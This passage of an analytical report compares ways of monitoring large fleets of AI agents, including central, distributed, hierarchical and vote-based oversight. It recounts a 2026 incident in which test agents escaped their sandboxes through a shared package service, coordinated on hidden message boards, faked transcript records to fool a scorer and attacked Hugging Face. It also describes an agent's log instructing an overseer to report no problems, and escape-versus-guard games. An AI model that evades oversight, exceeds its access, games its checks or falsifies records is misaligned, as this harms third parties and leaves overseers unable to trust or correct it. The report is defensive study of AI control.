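Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion about safety in general, using an even simpler pair of agents. One sends a number and stops. The other runs a dangerous program if it receives one particular number, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone on every input, but together they are unsafe whenever the numbers match. So no list of approved agents can include both members of every safe pair while leaving out at least one member of every unsafe pair. An operator could still ban the second agent, but would then lose its safe pairings too.

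A monitor that reads one agent at a time can miss harmful work split among several agents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a real case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A more capable monitor would not solve this if it still lacked the other agents' logs. Franco and Gershenson point out that a monitor able to read every agent's context would reduce the problem to judging a single agent. That problem is still hard, and it grows with the number of agents. For example, ten agents with only 10 possible states each have 10 billion possible combined states.

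This argument favours a more central monitor, at least where one organisation owns all the agents. The weakness comes from giving each agent a separate monitor, and dividing the monitoring among parties who don't share their logs would make it worse. Where agents have different owners, no one may be able to collect all the logs. Even single owners don't seem to use this advantage, since Anderson knows of no current monitoring protocol that examines more than individual agents' records.

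### Detection against the speed of agents

An alert that comes after the action can only limit the damage. The number of actions an agent takes before someone stops it is

actions before stopping = actions per hour × (hours to detect + hours to respond)

Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. In two hours, an agent in the example fleet takes about 42 actions on average, or 1,440 in a burst of one action every five seconds, and the whole fleet takes about 417,000. A two-hour delay may therefore be tolerable when one agent goes wrong, but not when the fault is in an instruction that all the agents share. One incident doesn't establish a typical detection time, and detection in the Meta case may have been unusually fast or slow.

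A monitor that checks each action before it takes effect has no detection delay for the actions it recognises as harmful, but it slows the agents. If each check takes two seconds, an agent that takes 500 actions a day waits about 17 minutes a day. If a more careful model takes 30 seconds per check, the agent waits more than four hours. This helps explain why the labs in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* use fast blocking classifiers for their most autonomous agents and have a frontier model review activity afterwards, but they discover any harm too subtle for the classifiers only after it has happened.

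Some engineers would rather restrict agents than watch them. A sandbox that blocks all but two hosts needs no time to detect a forbidden request. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such limits matter but object that someone has to predict a failure before writing a rule against it, whereas monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. According to Franco and Gershenson, a list of approved tools is also weak if one of the tools can run arbitrary code, because the monitor must then evaluate programs again.

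### Giving the monitor a wider view

Of the measures that make a single monitor more useful, the two-stage check has the best record at scale, because Anthropic runs it on real traffic. It makes monitoring cheaper and more accurate but doesn't by itself connect the logs of different agents. The proposals for connecting those logs have much less evidence behind them.

The most direct way to let a monitor see more is to pool logs. An organisation that owns all its agents can put their logs in one store and let the monitor search them together. This is harder when the agents have several owners. Srikumar and Nguyen note that when a bank's agents take on a new client, the records of what they did are spread among companies that don't share them. They propose a common format that would record which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy rules built in from the start.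 The format is still only a proposal, and although it would let one monitor read everyone's logs, it wouldn't oblige competitors to hand them over.

Logging less to save money can undermine pooling. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend borrowing from network security, where engineers log perhaps one packet in 1,000 and concentrate on the riskiest systems. But if a harm consists of two actions by different agents, a logger that keeps each action independently with a probability of one in 1,000 will keep both only one time in a million. An operator could avoid this by sampling whole tasks and keeping the logs of every agent that worked on them. Concentrating on risky agents can also miss part of a harm, because a low-risk agent that summarises meetings may pass its mistakes to one that approves loans.

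Structured handoffs address the problem by requiring agents to fill in fixed fields when they pass work to one another. Agents often send free text instead, which software can't easily check. The human-resources agent, for example, would have to supply a job title and a reference to the signed contract, and the IT agent's harness would block the account if the two didn't match. This would catch the clerk with an administrator's access. A false value in the correct format would still get through if the harness had nothing independent to check it against.

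An interaction graph helps the monitor decide which logs to read together. Each point in the graph is an agent or a shared resource, and each line is a message or a use of a resource. Suppose 1,000 agents with unrelated tasks all write to the same folder. Each log contains one ordinary file operation, but the graph shows 1,000 lines connected to that folder. Software can find the folder in a single pass through the day's actions, without making 50 million comparisons between logs, and the monitor can then read the 1,000 logs as a group.

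*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) proposes several measures to calculate from interaction graphs, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents. It describes multi-agent sandboxes that already log these graphs, and it cites Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, which records where each message came from so that investigators can later reconstruct what caused what. These are test environments, and the paper reports no experiments of its own. It concludes that control can no longer rely on centralised monitoring, but its measures require a view of the whole network, which is itself a central function.

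A graph also contains only logged contacts. According to Anderson, OpenAI's agents set up a message board, which OpenAI cleared away without noticing what it was, and the agents later built another. He warns that if developers train agents against a monitor, the agents may learn to communicate in ways it can't detect. False alarms are also likely to return, because almost every agent in a software company writes to the same code repository, and the monitor would have to tell that ordinary hub from a suspicious one.

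## What happens when the one mechanism fails

A monitor that occasionally misjudges an action still protects the fleet the rest of the time. If it is the only monitor and it breaks, all 10,000 agents lose protection at once. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked another company while several of OpenAI's safeguards were off, and the published investigations document that failure almost day by day.

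### How a central safeguard fails

In an outage, the mechanism stops responding, for example because its server loses power or receives more requests than it can handle. Outages are disruptive but usually easy to notice because requests go unanswered.

A faulty rule or update leaves the mechanism running but makes its decisions wrong. For example, an engineer who wants the monitor to ignore deletions in one test folder might exempt every folder by mistake. The monitor would still answer each request, and it might seem to have improved because it would raise fewer alerts. In an hour, the example fleet would take about 208,000 actions under the wrong rule. If the engineer had tried the rule on 100 agents first, those agents would have taken about 2,100 actions in that time.

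The mechanism is compromised when an outsider or one of the agents gains control of it. This can be worse than a faulty rule because the intruder chooses which actions to let through and may be able to make the logs look normal. A central mechanism also attracts intruders, since one break-in gives them power over the whole fleet.

People also switch safeguards off on purpose, to save money, speed up work or measure what a model can do without them. This is safe only if something else contains the agents in the meantime.

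Whoever controls the mechanism can also misuse it. An administrator could exempt a favourite project from monitoring, or a marketplace's operator could suspend a competitor's agents and call it a safety measure. Testing the software would not reveal this misuse, because the software would be working as instructed.

### Failing open and failing closed

When the safeguard stops responding, a system that fails open lets its agents continue without protection, while one that fails closed stops them until the safeguard is working again.

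Suppose the example fleet's monitor is down for two hours, in which the agents would normally take about 417,000 actions. Assume again that 5 of the 5 million daily actions are harmful and that the monitor normally catches 80% of them. Failing open lets through, on average, one extra harmful action for every three outages. Failing closed loses 20,000 agent-hours of work per outage. On these figures, stopping the fleet is worthwhile only if preventing one harmful action is worth more than 60,000 agent-hours. An operator would probably let agents that sort documents continue but stop agents that move customers' money.

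This calculation assumes that outages happen at random. If an agent or an attacker can cause one, failing open rewards them for disabling the monitor, and far more of the actions during the outage may be harmful. Failing closed removes that reward, but then anyone who can crash the monitor can halt every agent in the company. Stopping can also do damage, because an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave the data split between the old location and the new one.

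An operator can also set the harness to fail closed only for risky actions. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, a harness that held only irreversible actions would hold about 3,300 in two hours and let the rest through. It would have to recognise those actions without the monitor, so each agent would need a local copy of some simple rules.

Neither setting helps with a faulty rule, a compromise or misuse, because the monitor still responds. To detect a faulty rule, the operator could send the monitor a known dangerous command every few minutes, in a form that can't take effect, and stop the fleet if the monitor approves it. An intruder who had learned to recognise these tests could still make the monitor pass them.

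### One guard for all, or one for each agent

Suppose each guard, a mechanism that checks agents' actions, has a 0.001 chance of being out of order on a given day. An operator could use one guard for the whole example fleet, one for each agent, or something in between, such as 100 guards that each check 100 agents. The table assumes that guards fail independently.

| | One guard for all | 100 guards | One guard per agent |
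|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of unguarded agents | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one agent is unguarded | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| Chance that at least 1,000 agents are unguarded | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Average harm, if harm is the square of the number unguarded | 100,000 | 1,100 | 110 |

An average of 10 agents are unguarded per day in every case, but the daily numbers are spread very differently. A single guard for all the agents works for about three years on average, then fails and leaves all 10,000 unguarded at once. With one guard per agent, between 4 and 16 agents are unguarded on most days, and 30 or more on only about one day in 4 million. However, the chance that every local guard works on a given day is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%, so at least one agent is almost always unguarded.

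Local guards are therefore better when harm grows faster than the number of unguarded agents. This happens when agents combine their efforts or when repairs can't keep up. An engineer can restore ten wrongly deleted folders in an afternoon, but losing 10,000 might shut the company down for weeks. The central guard is better when a single agent can do nearly all the damage, for instance by publishing every customer's records.

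The central guard's advantage shrinks as an unguarded agent becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe. If each unguarded agent has a one in 1,000 chance of causing one that day, the daily risk is about 0.1% with a central guard and 1% with local guards. If the chance is one in a million, the daily risk is about 0.001% with either.

Giving every guard the same failure rate may understate the central guard's reliability, because a company can assign a full-time team to one guard but not to each of 10,000. If that team reduced the central guard's failure rate to one in 10,000, the average number of unguarded agents would fall from 10 to 1. Assuming that guards fail independently understates the risk that local guards will fail together. If they all run the same software, one faulty update can disable them all, and the operator has to maintain 10,000 guards without being any safer against that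 failure.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a published hacking test that OpenAI was running on its models. To pass a task, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from those 198.

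OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox without direct internet access. The sandboxes shared a service called Artifactory, which let agents install software packages without contacting the public internet, so it was a central safeguard. The agents turned it into a message board and found ways to reach the internet through it.

OpenAI had several chances to notice before the attack on Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July.

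| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
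| 5 July | An alert followed Artifactory's outage, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion | Hugging Face locked the agents out and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and connected them to the attack on 20 July |

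The Artifactory outage, which interrupted everyone's work, was much easier to notice than the compromise of the same service, which let the agents keep working. The agents' own traffic overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. By then, agents had held administrator access for nine days, which OpenAI discovered only while dealing with the outage.

Anderson said that OpenAI cleared the first message board without noticing it. That is true of the leaders in charge of the July response, but other employees had seen the board in May and June, and this warning didn't reach the leaders who needed it.

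#### How the agents made one another more dangerous

On 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents created new message boards and regained internet access. METR found that more than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

Harm almost certainly grew faster than the number of agents. When one agent found working Hugging Face login details, it posted them for the others to use. Other agents volunteered for experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would help the group learn how the test was scored. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in.

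These findings are somewhat uncertain because METR had to rely on AI agents to analyse the roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of which were extremely long. METR caught these agents making errors and expects it missed others. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, also did the analysis, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had presented a misleading picture.

### Whether OpenAI had switched off its monitoring

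Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, also writes that OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring systems during these evaluations. That is true of only some of the missing safeguards.

OpenAI left off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking activity because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had also intentionally not enabled the deployment safeguards from a post published that week. That post, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), describes monitoring an agent's whole course of action instead of judging each step alone, so at least one kind of monitoring was off by choice.

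The monitors that read agents' reasoning seem to have been absent because OpenAI had not applied them to these tests, rather than because it had disabled them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists them among the safeguards that the company had not extended to all internal evaluations. According to the technical report, OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring on its internal coding agents.

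Some oversight was active throughout. OpenAI restricted network access, and its security tools monitored for unusual network and account activity. These tools raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July, but they weren't designed to detect whether an agent was still doing its task.

The incident is therefore not evidence that a central monitor of agents' actions or reasoning fails when it is running, and it is only weak evidence that one would have succeeded. OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but during its investigation it had used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this behaviour. METR thinks the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded any assessment of how well safeguards worked. Even a timely alert might not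 have been enough, because staff had already received one on 27 June and left the test running.

A monitor also may not have been able to trust the logs. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record to show one command while they ran another. All the cases it found were small trials meant to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders see. The two accounts may concern different records, but METR found the fakes in transcripts that OpenAI had given it. The agents didn't seem interested in hiding their reasoning, which is an argument for monitoring reasoning as well as actions.

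### Would distribution have helped?

Separate guards might have kept the group small. Suppose OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, each with its own guard and a 0.001 chance that the guard was not working. About 20 agents would have been unguarded, and at the rate seen in July, about one of them would have joined the main message board. That agent could still have done harm, but it would have had almost no other agents to share its discoveries with.

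That estimate assumes that guards fail by accident and independently. In July, OpenAI chose to run a set of tests without certain safeguards. Replacing one central guard with 20,000 local ones would have made no difference while one organisation decided when to use them, because the same choice would have switched them all off just as easily. Requiring a second team to approve such a choice might have helped more.

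Hugging Face provides better evidence for distributed oversight. It had its own security team and reasons to look for intruders, and it stopped the activity on its systems six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered its own role three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login details that the agents had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because they had been used in the attack. However, Hugging Face was the victim, and its defences worked only after the agents had copied private data and code. A separate company that detects agents only after they have harmed its own systems is a poor substitute for an overseer that can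 see them beforehand.

However, with a more central response process, OpenAI might not have missed the warnings. Different groups there knew about the message board, the internet access and the outage, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests put the facts together in time.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since centralised its monitoring and response further. It now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI's technical report also describes a single process for responding to misaligned behaviour, with clearer rules about who can pause an experiment, and software to halt evaluations anywhere in the company.

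Containment at OpenAI now depends less on any single part. High-risk agents run behind two separate layers of network restrictions, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of computers, so a break-in at one layer should not open the other. OpenAI is also adding automated probes to test whether its controls still work. These changes address the original problem with Artifactory, a shared service with a flaw that gave agents in many sandboxes a way out.

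Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

Thirty minutes may still be too long. OpenAI aims to notify staff within half an hour of detecting a problem, so an agent might run for an hour before anyone has to stop it. On 11 July, the agents posted Hugging Face's live system credentials to the message board only 26 minutes after they first managed to read its internal data. The rule would have prevented the posting only if an earlier alert had already led staff to pause the test.

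Stopping everything also took much longer than deciding to stop. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, and by 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the research model behind most of the attack and with closely related models. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. OpenAI eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases. This would remove the wait for a human decision, but a false alarm could end an experiment before anyone had checked the alarm.

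## Layers of AI overseers with people at the top

In June 2026, some of OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders who could have stopped the tests did not know about it. Large organisations try to keep leaders informed by giving each manager a small team and having managers report upwards. A tree of overseers, with AI systems at the lower levels and people at the top, applies the same idea to agents. Each overseer checks a fixed number of agents or lower overseers, settles what it can and passes the rest to the level above.

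### The arithmetic of the tree

With ten per overseer, the example fleet of 10,000 agents needs 1,000 overseers to read the agents' actions, 100 to check those overseers, ten to check the 100, and one person at the top. That makes four levels and 1,111 overseers, all but one of them AI systems. Each overseer at the bottom reads 5,000 actions a day, and the person reads ten reports. For *N* agents and *b* per overseer, the general formulas are

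levels = log *N* / log *b*

overseers = (*N* − 1) / (*b* − 1)

A fleet of 100,000 agents would need a fifth level and 11,111 overseers, but the person would still read only ten reports.

Those reports stay short only if every level settles most of what it receives. Suppose each bottom overseer passes up five cases a day. The overseer above it then receives 50, and if it settles 90% of them, it also passes up five. The person at the top gets 50 cases a day. If the two middle levels settled only 80% of their cases, the person would get 200.

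Ten is an arbitrary choice, though there is some evidence for small groups. *SWARM+* (2026) tests how software agents can agree on which of them should take each computing job. Agreement became impractically slow beyond about 30 agents when they all had to consult one another, while a hierarchy with groups of ten or fewer could decide in under a second. These results don't show how well an overseer can judge ten agents, because they only concern speed.

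### What gets lost on the way up

If each of the four levels, including the person, recognises 90% of the real problems it receives, about 66% of problems will reach the person and be recognised (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To raise that to 90%, each level would have to recognise over 97%. If the person were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's study, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the other levels stayed at 90%, the person would recognise only about 10% of the original problems.

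Even 90% per level may be optimistic. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, measured how much information AI research agents carry from one step to the next. The data include 16,082 cases in which an agent received a list of web search results and then wrote its next message. When the list had one result, the agent used or mentioned it only 57% of the time. If every extra level lost that much, a four-level tree would deliver about 19% of the findings that a single reader would. The figure falls to 15% when the model includes the chance that a lower agent misunderstands its instructions.

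These losses probably overestimate how many alarms would be lost, because an agent may ignore a search result that is useless, whereas an overseer's main job is to pass on problems. But they show that AI systems drop a lot of information when nobody has told them exactly what to keep.

Narrower groups would not necessarily help. Rong He models the chance that a reader of *b* items keeps any one of them as *C* × *b*^−δ, where *C* is the 57% and δ, about 0.34, measures how much crowding hurts. Over *k* levels, the chance that an item reaches the top is

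*C*^*k* × *N*^−δ

The crowding term depends only on the total number of items, so a tree of small groups loses as much to crowding as one large group. Each level of the tree then loses another factor of *C*.

Depth does protect the record that the top overseer works from. Suppose each item has a 2% chance of being wrong. A single reader of 10,000 items will almost certainly absorb some errors, but a reader of ten has an 82% chance of absorbing none. Given both this benefit and the problems lost at each level, the model's best depth for 10,000 items is three levels, with about 22 items per overseer. That tree would need only 477 overseers, and if each level passed on 90% of problems, 73% would reach the top. However, each bottom overseer would have to read 11,000 actions a day.

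#### False reassurance

A missed alarm leaves the person uninformed, but false reassurance is worse because it makes them more confident because of a failed check. Suppose each of the ten reports covers 1,000 agents, and each group has a 10% chance of a serious problem on a given day. Together, the three AI levels report 73% of problems to the person and never raise false alarms. A clean report then lowers the chance of a problem in that group from 10% to about 3%. But when all ten reports are clean, the chance that at least one group has a problem is still about 25%.

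AI systems can also accept false assurances too easily. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that spotted an error in a piece of code but accepted the same code once it carried a comment claiming that the bug had been corrected. Such comments could mislead all six multi-agent systems in the study. These systems used older models, but if a summary passes through three levels of overseers, an unfounded claim that a bug is fixed could go unchallenged at each one. The person at the top could guard against this by opening a few raw logs each day and comparing them with the reports.

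#### Problems that span branches

The tree can also split the evidence of a single harmful act between overseers. If two agents picked at random from the example fleet each do half of something harmful, there is a 90% chance that their only shared overseer is the person at the top. That person will hear of neither half if each looks harmless. An operator can reduce this risk by placing agents that work together under the same overseer.

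That may not be enough if the agents hide their cooperation. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that even an observer who sees every message may be unable to tell coordination from innocent interaction.

In urgent cases, a direct line from every overseer to the person at the top would avoid the losses in the layers between them. It would have to be reserved for severe cases, because if each of the 1,000 bottom overseers raised one false alert every 20 days, the person would receive 50 false alerts a day.

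### Weaker overseers and stronger agents

Arranging overseers in a tree adds more of them without making them more capable. Nested scalable oversight is meant for agents that are more capable than any available overseer. A trusted weak model supervises a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger one. A related training method, recursive reward modelling, builds a hierarchy of models that score other models' work, with human judgment at its base.

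Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often this would work. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to evade it. They rated each model in both roles with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If the Guard's score is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*,

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

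The Guard has a 50% chance of success when the scores are equal and a 9% chance when its score is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The table shows their predicted success rates when the model at the end of the chain is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability and the chain has the best number of steps.

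| Game | The Guard's task | Role in which extra ability helps more | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Vote out the one secret enemy among six players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

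Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge could be right half the time just by guessing. Success rates fall further as the capability gap between the overseer and the AI it oversees widens.

Each extra step makes the individual contests easier for the Guard but adds another one that it has to win. The next table shows two invented games with a 400-point gap in general ability, where each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's score as Guard or Houdini. A Guard scores 400 points higher than an equally capable Houdini in one game and the same in the other.

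| Steps | Chance that every step succeeds, Guard favoured | Chance that every step succeeds, even game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

So nesting helps only when the task favours the overseer, and even then too many steps do harm. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight in which the overseer has this advantage.

These percentages are rough because the researchers ran only single-step games and calculated the results for longer chains from fitted curves, assuming that one step's outcome doesn't affect another's. The Houdinis had also been told to deceive and hadn't learned to do so through training. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better, but real attackers could improve at both.

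Later work has not produced a reliable chain of overseers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops a protocol with formal guarantees for agents that take a series of actions, but it uses a different method and does not test nested oversight. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that it is too early to rank oversight methods for working agents. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production. Labs do have shallower hierarchies, such as Anthropic's automated review of transcripts, which passes a few transcripts to people.

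### Central, hierarchical and independent groups compared

Most experiments on how to organise agents measure whether a group completes its task. They are still useful here because they show whether one agent's mistake spreads or another agent corrects it.

The largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using nine models from three developers and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning. In independent groups, the agents never communicated, and the system simply joined their answers. In central groups, an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results. In peer groups, the agents debated until they agreed.

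| Structure | Tasks completed | Reasoning turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peer debate | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Central orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator plus peer contact | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The amplification figures, 17 for independent agents and about four for centrally coordinated ones, measure the extra computing work that coordination failures cause relative to a single agent, not the number of errors. Kim and colleagues estimated this work from records of the agents' activity, and put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates in the table imply a ratio of about 1.2 for independent agents and 1.0 for central groups.

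A simple model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) confirms that 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. In the model, a group of *n* agents gives a wrong result if any agent's error goes uncaught, so the group fails at most *n* times as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues tested no more than nine agents, so the ratio could be at most nine. In the same model, a checker that catches 80% of errors cuts the failure rate of ten agents, each with a 1% chance of error, from 9.6% to about 2%.

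Even the benefit of central checking depends on the task. Groups with a central orchestrator scored 81% higher than a single agent in financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions in parallel, but 50% lower in a planning game where each step depended on the last. Error amplification did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups.

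#### Groups with a faulty member

Huang and colleagues made one agent in each group faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. They compared three structures: chains, in which each agent passes work to the next; groups of equals; and hierarchies in which a higher-level agent compares several answers. The groups had two to five agents, ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and worked on code, mathematics, translation and judging text.

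Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat groups and 23.7% in chains. The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because the paper's conclusion instead reports drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchies under its two methods of introducing faults. The paper tested only two systems for each structure, and the systems differed in more than structure.

In the main experiment, the faulty agent was always a worker. Performance fell further when Huang and colleagues put the fault in an agent that assigns tasks. In one system, the score for writing code was 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. They also added an inspector that read and corrected every message, which raised the score of a three-agent chain from 43.3 to 74.4, close to the 76.2 the chain achieved without a faulty agent. Because the inspector is a central mechanism, this result is stronger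 evidence for checking messages than for hierarchy.

#### Evidence from 2026

Newer studies don't straightforwardly replicate the advantage of central or hierarchical groups. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors spread quickly to the whole group when messages passed through a hub, and accumulated more slowly in a decentralised network. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses MAS-FIRE, an experiment that injected artificial faults into three multi-agent designs. It finds that no design was best overall, and notes that a failed orchestrator does more damage than a failed worker. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how each agent responds to errors in what it receives, then combines those measurements to predict how far errors will spread through the system.

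These findings are compatible if a hub's effect depends on whether it checks messages or merely relays them. A hub that catches an error protects every worker downstream, but one that accepts the error passes it on to all of them. In a tree of overseers, this is a reason to let the AI overseers read agents' output, report problems and pause agents, but not send them new instructions. A mistaken overseer could then miss a problem or stop useful work, but it couldn't spread its mistake to the agents below.

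A hierarchy that corrects task errors might still allow safety failures. Everyone in the group has a reason to correct a wrong financial figure, because it makes the task fail. But a dangerous action may help the task succeed, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on their test. An orchestrator whose goal is to finish the task might approve such an action. None of these experiments shows how often a hierarchy would catch an agent that was trying to avoid detection, or how a group of thousands would behave.

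### Flawed overseers and a single top

Bisconti and colleagues object that AI overseers resemble the agents they check and can inherit their biases. If overseers also adopt one another's judgments, they may fail together. In a tree, higher levels do little to correct this because they receive only what lower levels pass up. If all 1,000 bottom overseers run the same model, and that model misclassifies one kind of data theft as a routine backup, no report of it will reach the person at the top.

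They answer their own objection by proposing varied sources of evidence, more than one way to observe agents, and separate authority for different overseers. For example, each second-level overseer could run a different model and read 1% of the raw actions of the 100 agents below it, or 500 actions a day. Sampling is more likely to catch repeated thefts than a single one, and this check would work only if the two models made different mistakes.

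Overseers can pick up faults from agents, as well as having the same faults to begin with. Bisconti and colleagues describe "prompt infection", in which one model treats text from another as an instruction. An agent could write an instruction in its log for the overseer to report no problems, and the overseer might copy it into its own report. Reports with fixed fields would leave less room for such text.

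Another reply is to limit what a flawed overseer can do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an AI component that learns from a responsible person's past decisions. It could refuse an agent's request, narrow it or demand further approval, but only the person could approve it. If the person always approved a certain kind of request, the component could propose a rule allowing such requests, which the person would approve once. A mistake by the component would then usually cause a delay instead of harm.

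This arrangement protects against wrongful approval by the AI, but the person must still handle the approvals, which are most of a reviewer's work. The proposed rules would reduce that load. But if a tired person had approved nearly everything, the component would learn to refuse very little, and those approvals would seem to justify rules that allowed too much. The learning component is still only planned, so there is no evidence of how it would perform.

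The person at the top of the tree remains a single point of failure, but designers can choose how much depends on that person. If lower overseers can only send reports, nobody can stop any of the 10,000 agents while the person is absent. Letting each overseer pause the agents below it keeps most of the protection running during an absence, though decisions on the hardest cases are delayed until the person returns or a deputy takes over. Under this design, a failed overseer at the bottom leaves ten agents unchecked.

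Even with both measures, whoever chooses the model and writes the instructions for the 1,110 AI overseers could still disable every level of the tree at once.

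## Votes among several overseers

In a tree, each group of agents depends on one overseer at the bottom, and a broken or hacked overseer can hide whatever its agents do. An operator could instead have several overseers check the same action and vote on it. The vote has to survive Byzantine faults, such as an overseer that tells one of the others to block the action and another to allow it. Computer scientists worked out how to do that in the early 1980s, but it is much less certain that AI overseers make different enough mistakes for a vote to be worthwhile.

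### Why three overseers are not enough

Engineers once assumed that three computers could tolerate one faulty one. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved them wrong for Byzantine faults. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the problem as a story about the generals of a Byzantine army camped around a city. They must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. If up to *f* of the *n* participants are faulty, the honest ones can be certain of agreeing only if

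*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Suppose overseer A tells B to block an action and tells C to allow it. After B and C share what A told them, B has an order from A to block and a report from C that A said "allow". B would have received the same two messages if A had honestly told both of them to block and C were lying. In that case B ought to block, and since it can't tell the two cases apart, it blocks in both. By the same reasoning C allows the action, so the two honest overseers do opposite things. Adding a fourth overseer, D, solves the problem. If A is the liar, B, C and D honestly report what A told them, so all three hold the same set of reports and a majority rule gives them the same answer.

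The bound assumes that every participant can contact every other, that messages arrive intact and on time, and that the recipient knows who sent them. It also assumes that nobody can prove what someone else said. Digital signatures make such proof possible, because B could show C the signed order from A. Then 2*f* + 1 participants are enough, so ten overseers could tolerate four faulty ones instead of three. On a network with unpredictable delays, however, an overseer can't distinguish a slow colleague from a silent one, and the original bound applies even with signatures. The bound also assumes a fixed membership. If an attacker could add fake overseers, they could outvote the real ones.

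### One decision by ten overseers

A group of ten overseers can tolerate three faulty members if each decision requires a quorum of seven votes. A larger quorum would prevent the group from deciding when three members stay silent. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, of whom at most three are faulty, so at least one honest overseer belongs to both and won't endorse two different decisions. With only nine overseers, the quorum could be no larger than six, and two groups of six might share only the three faulty members.

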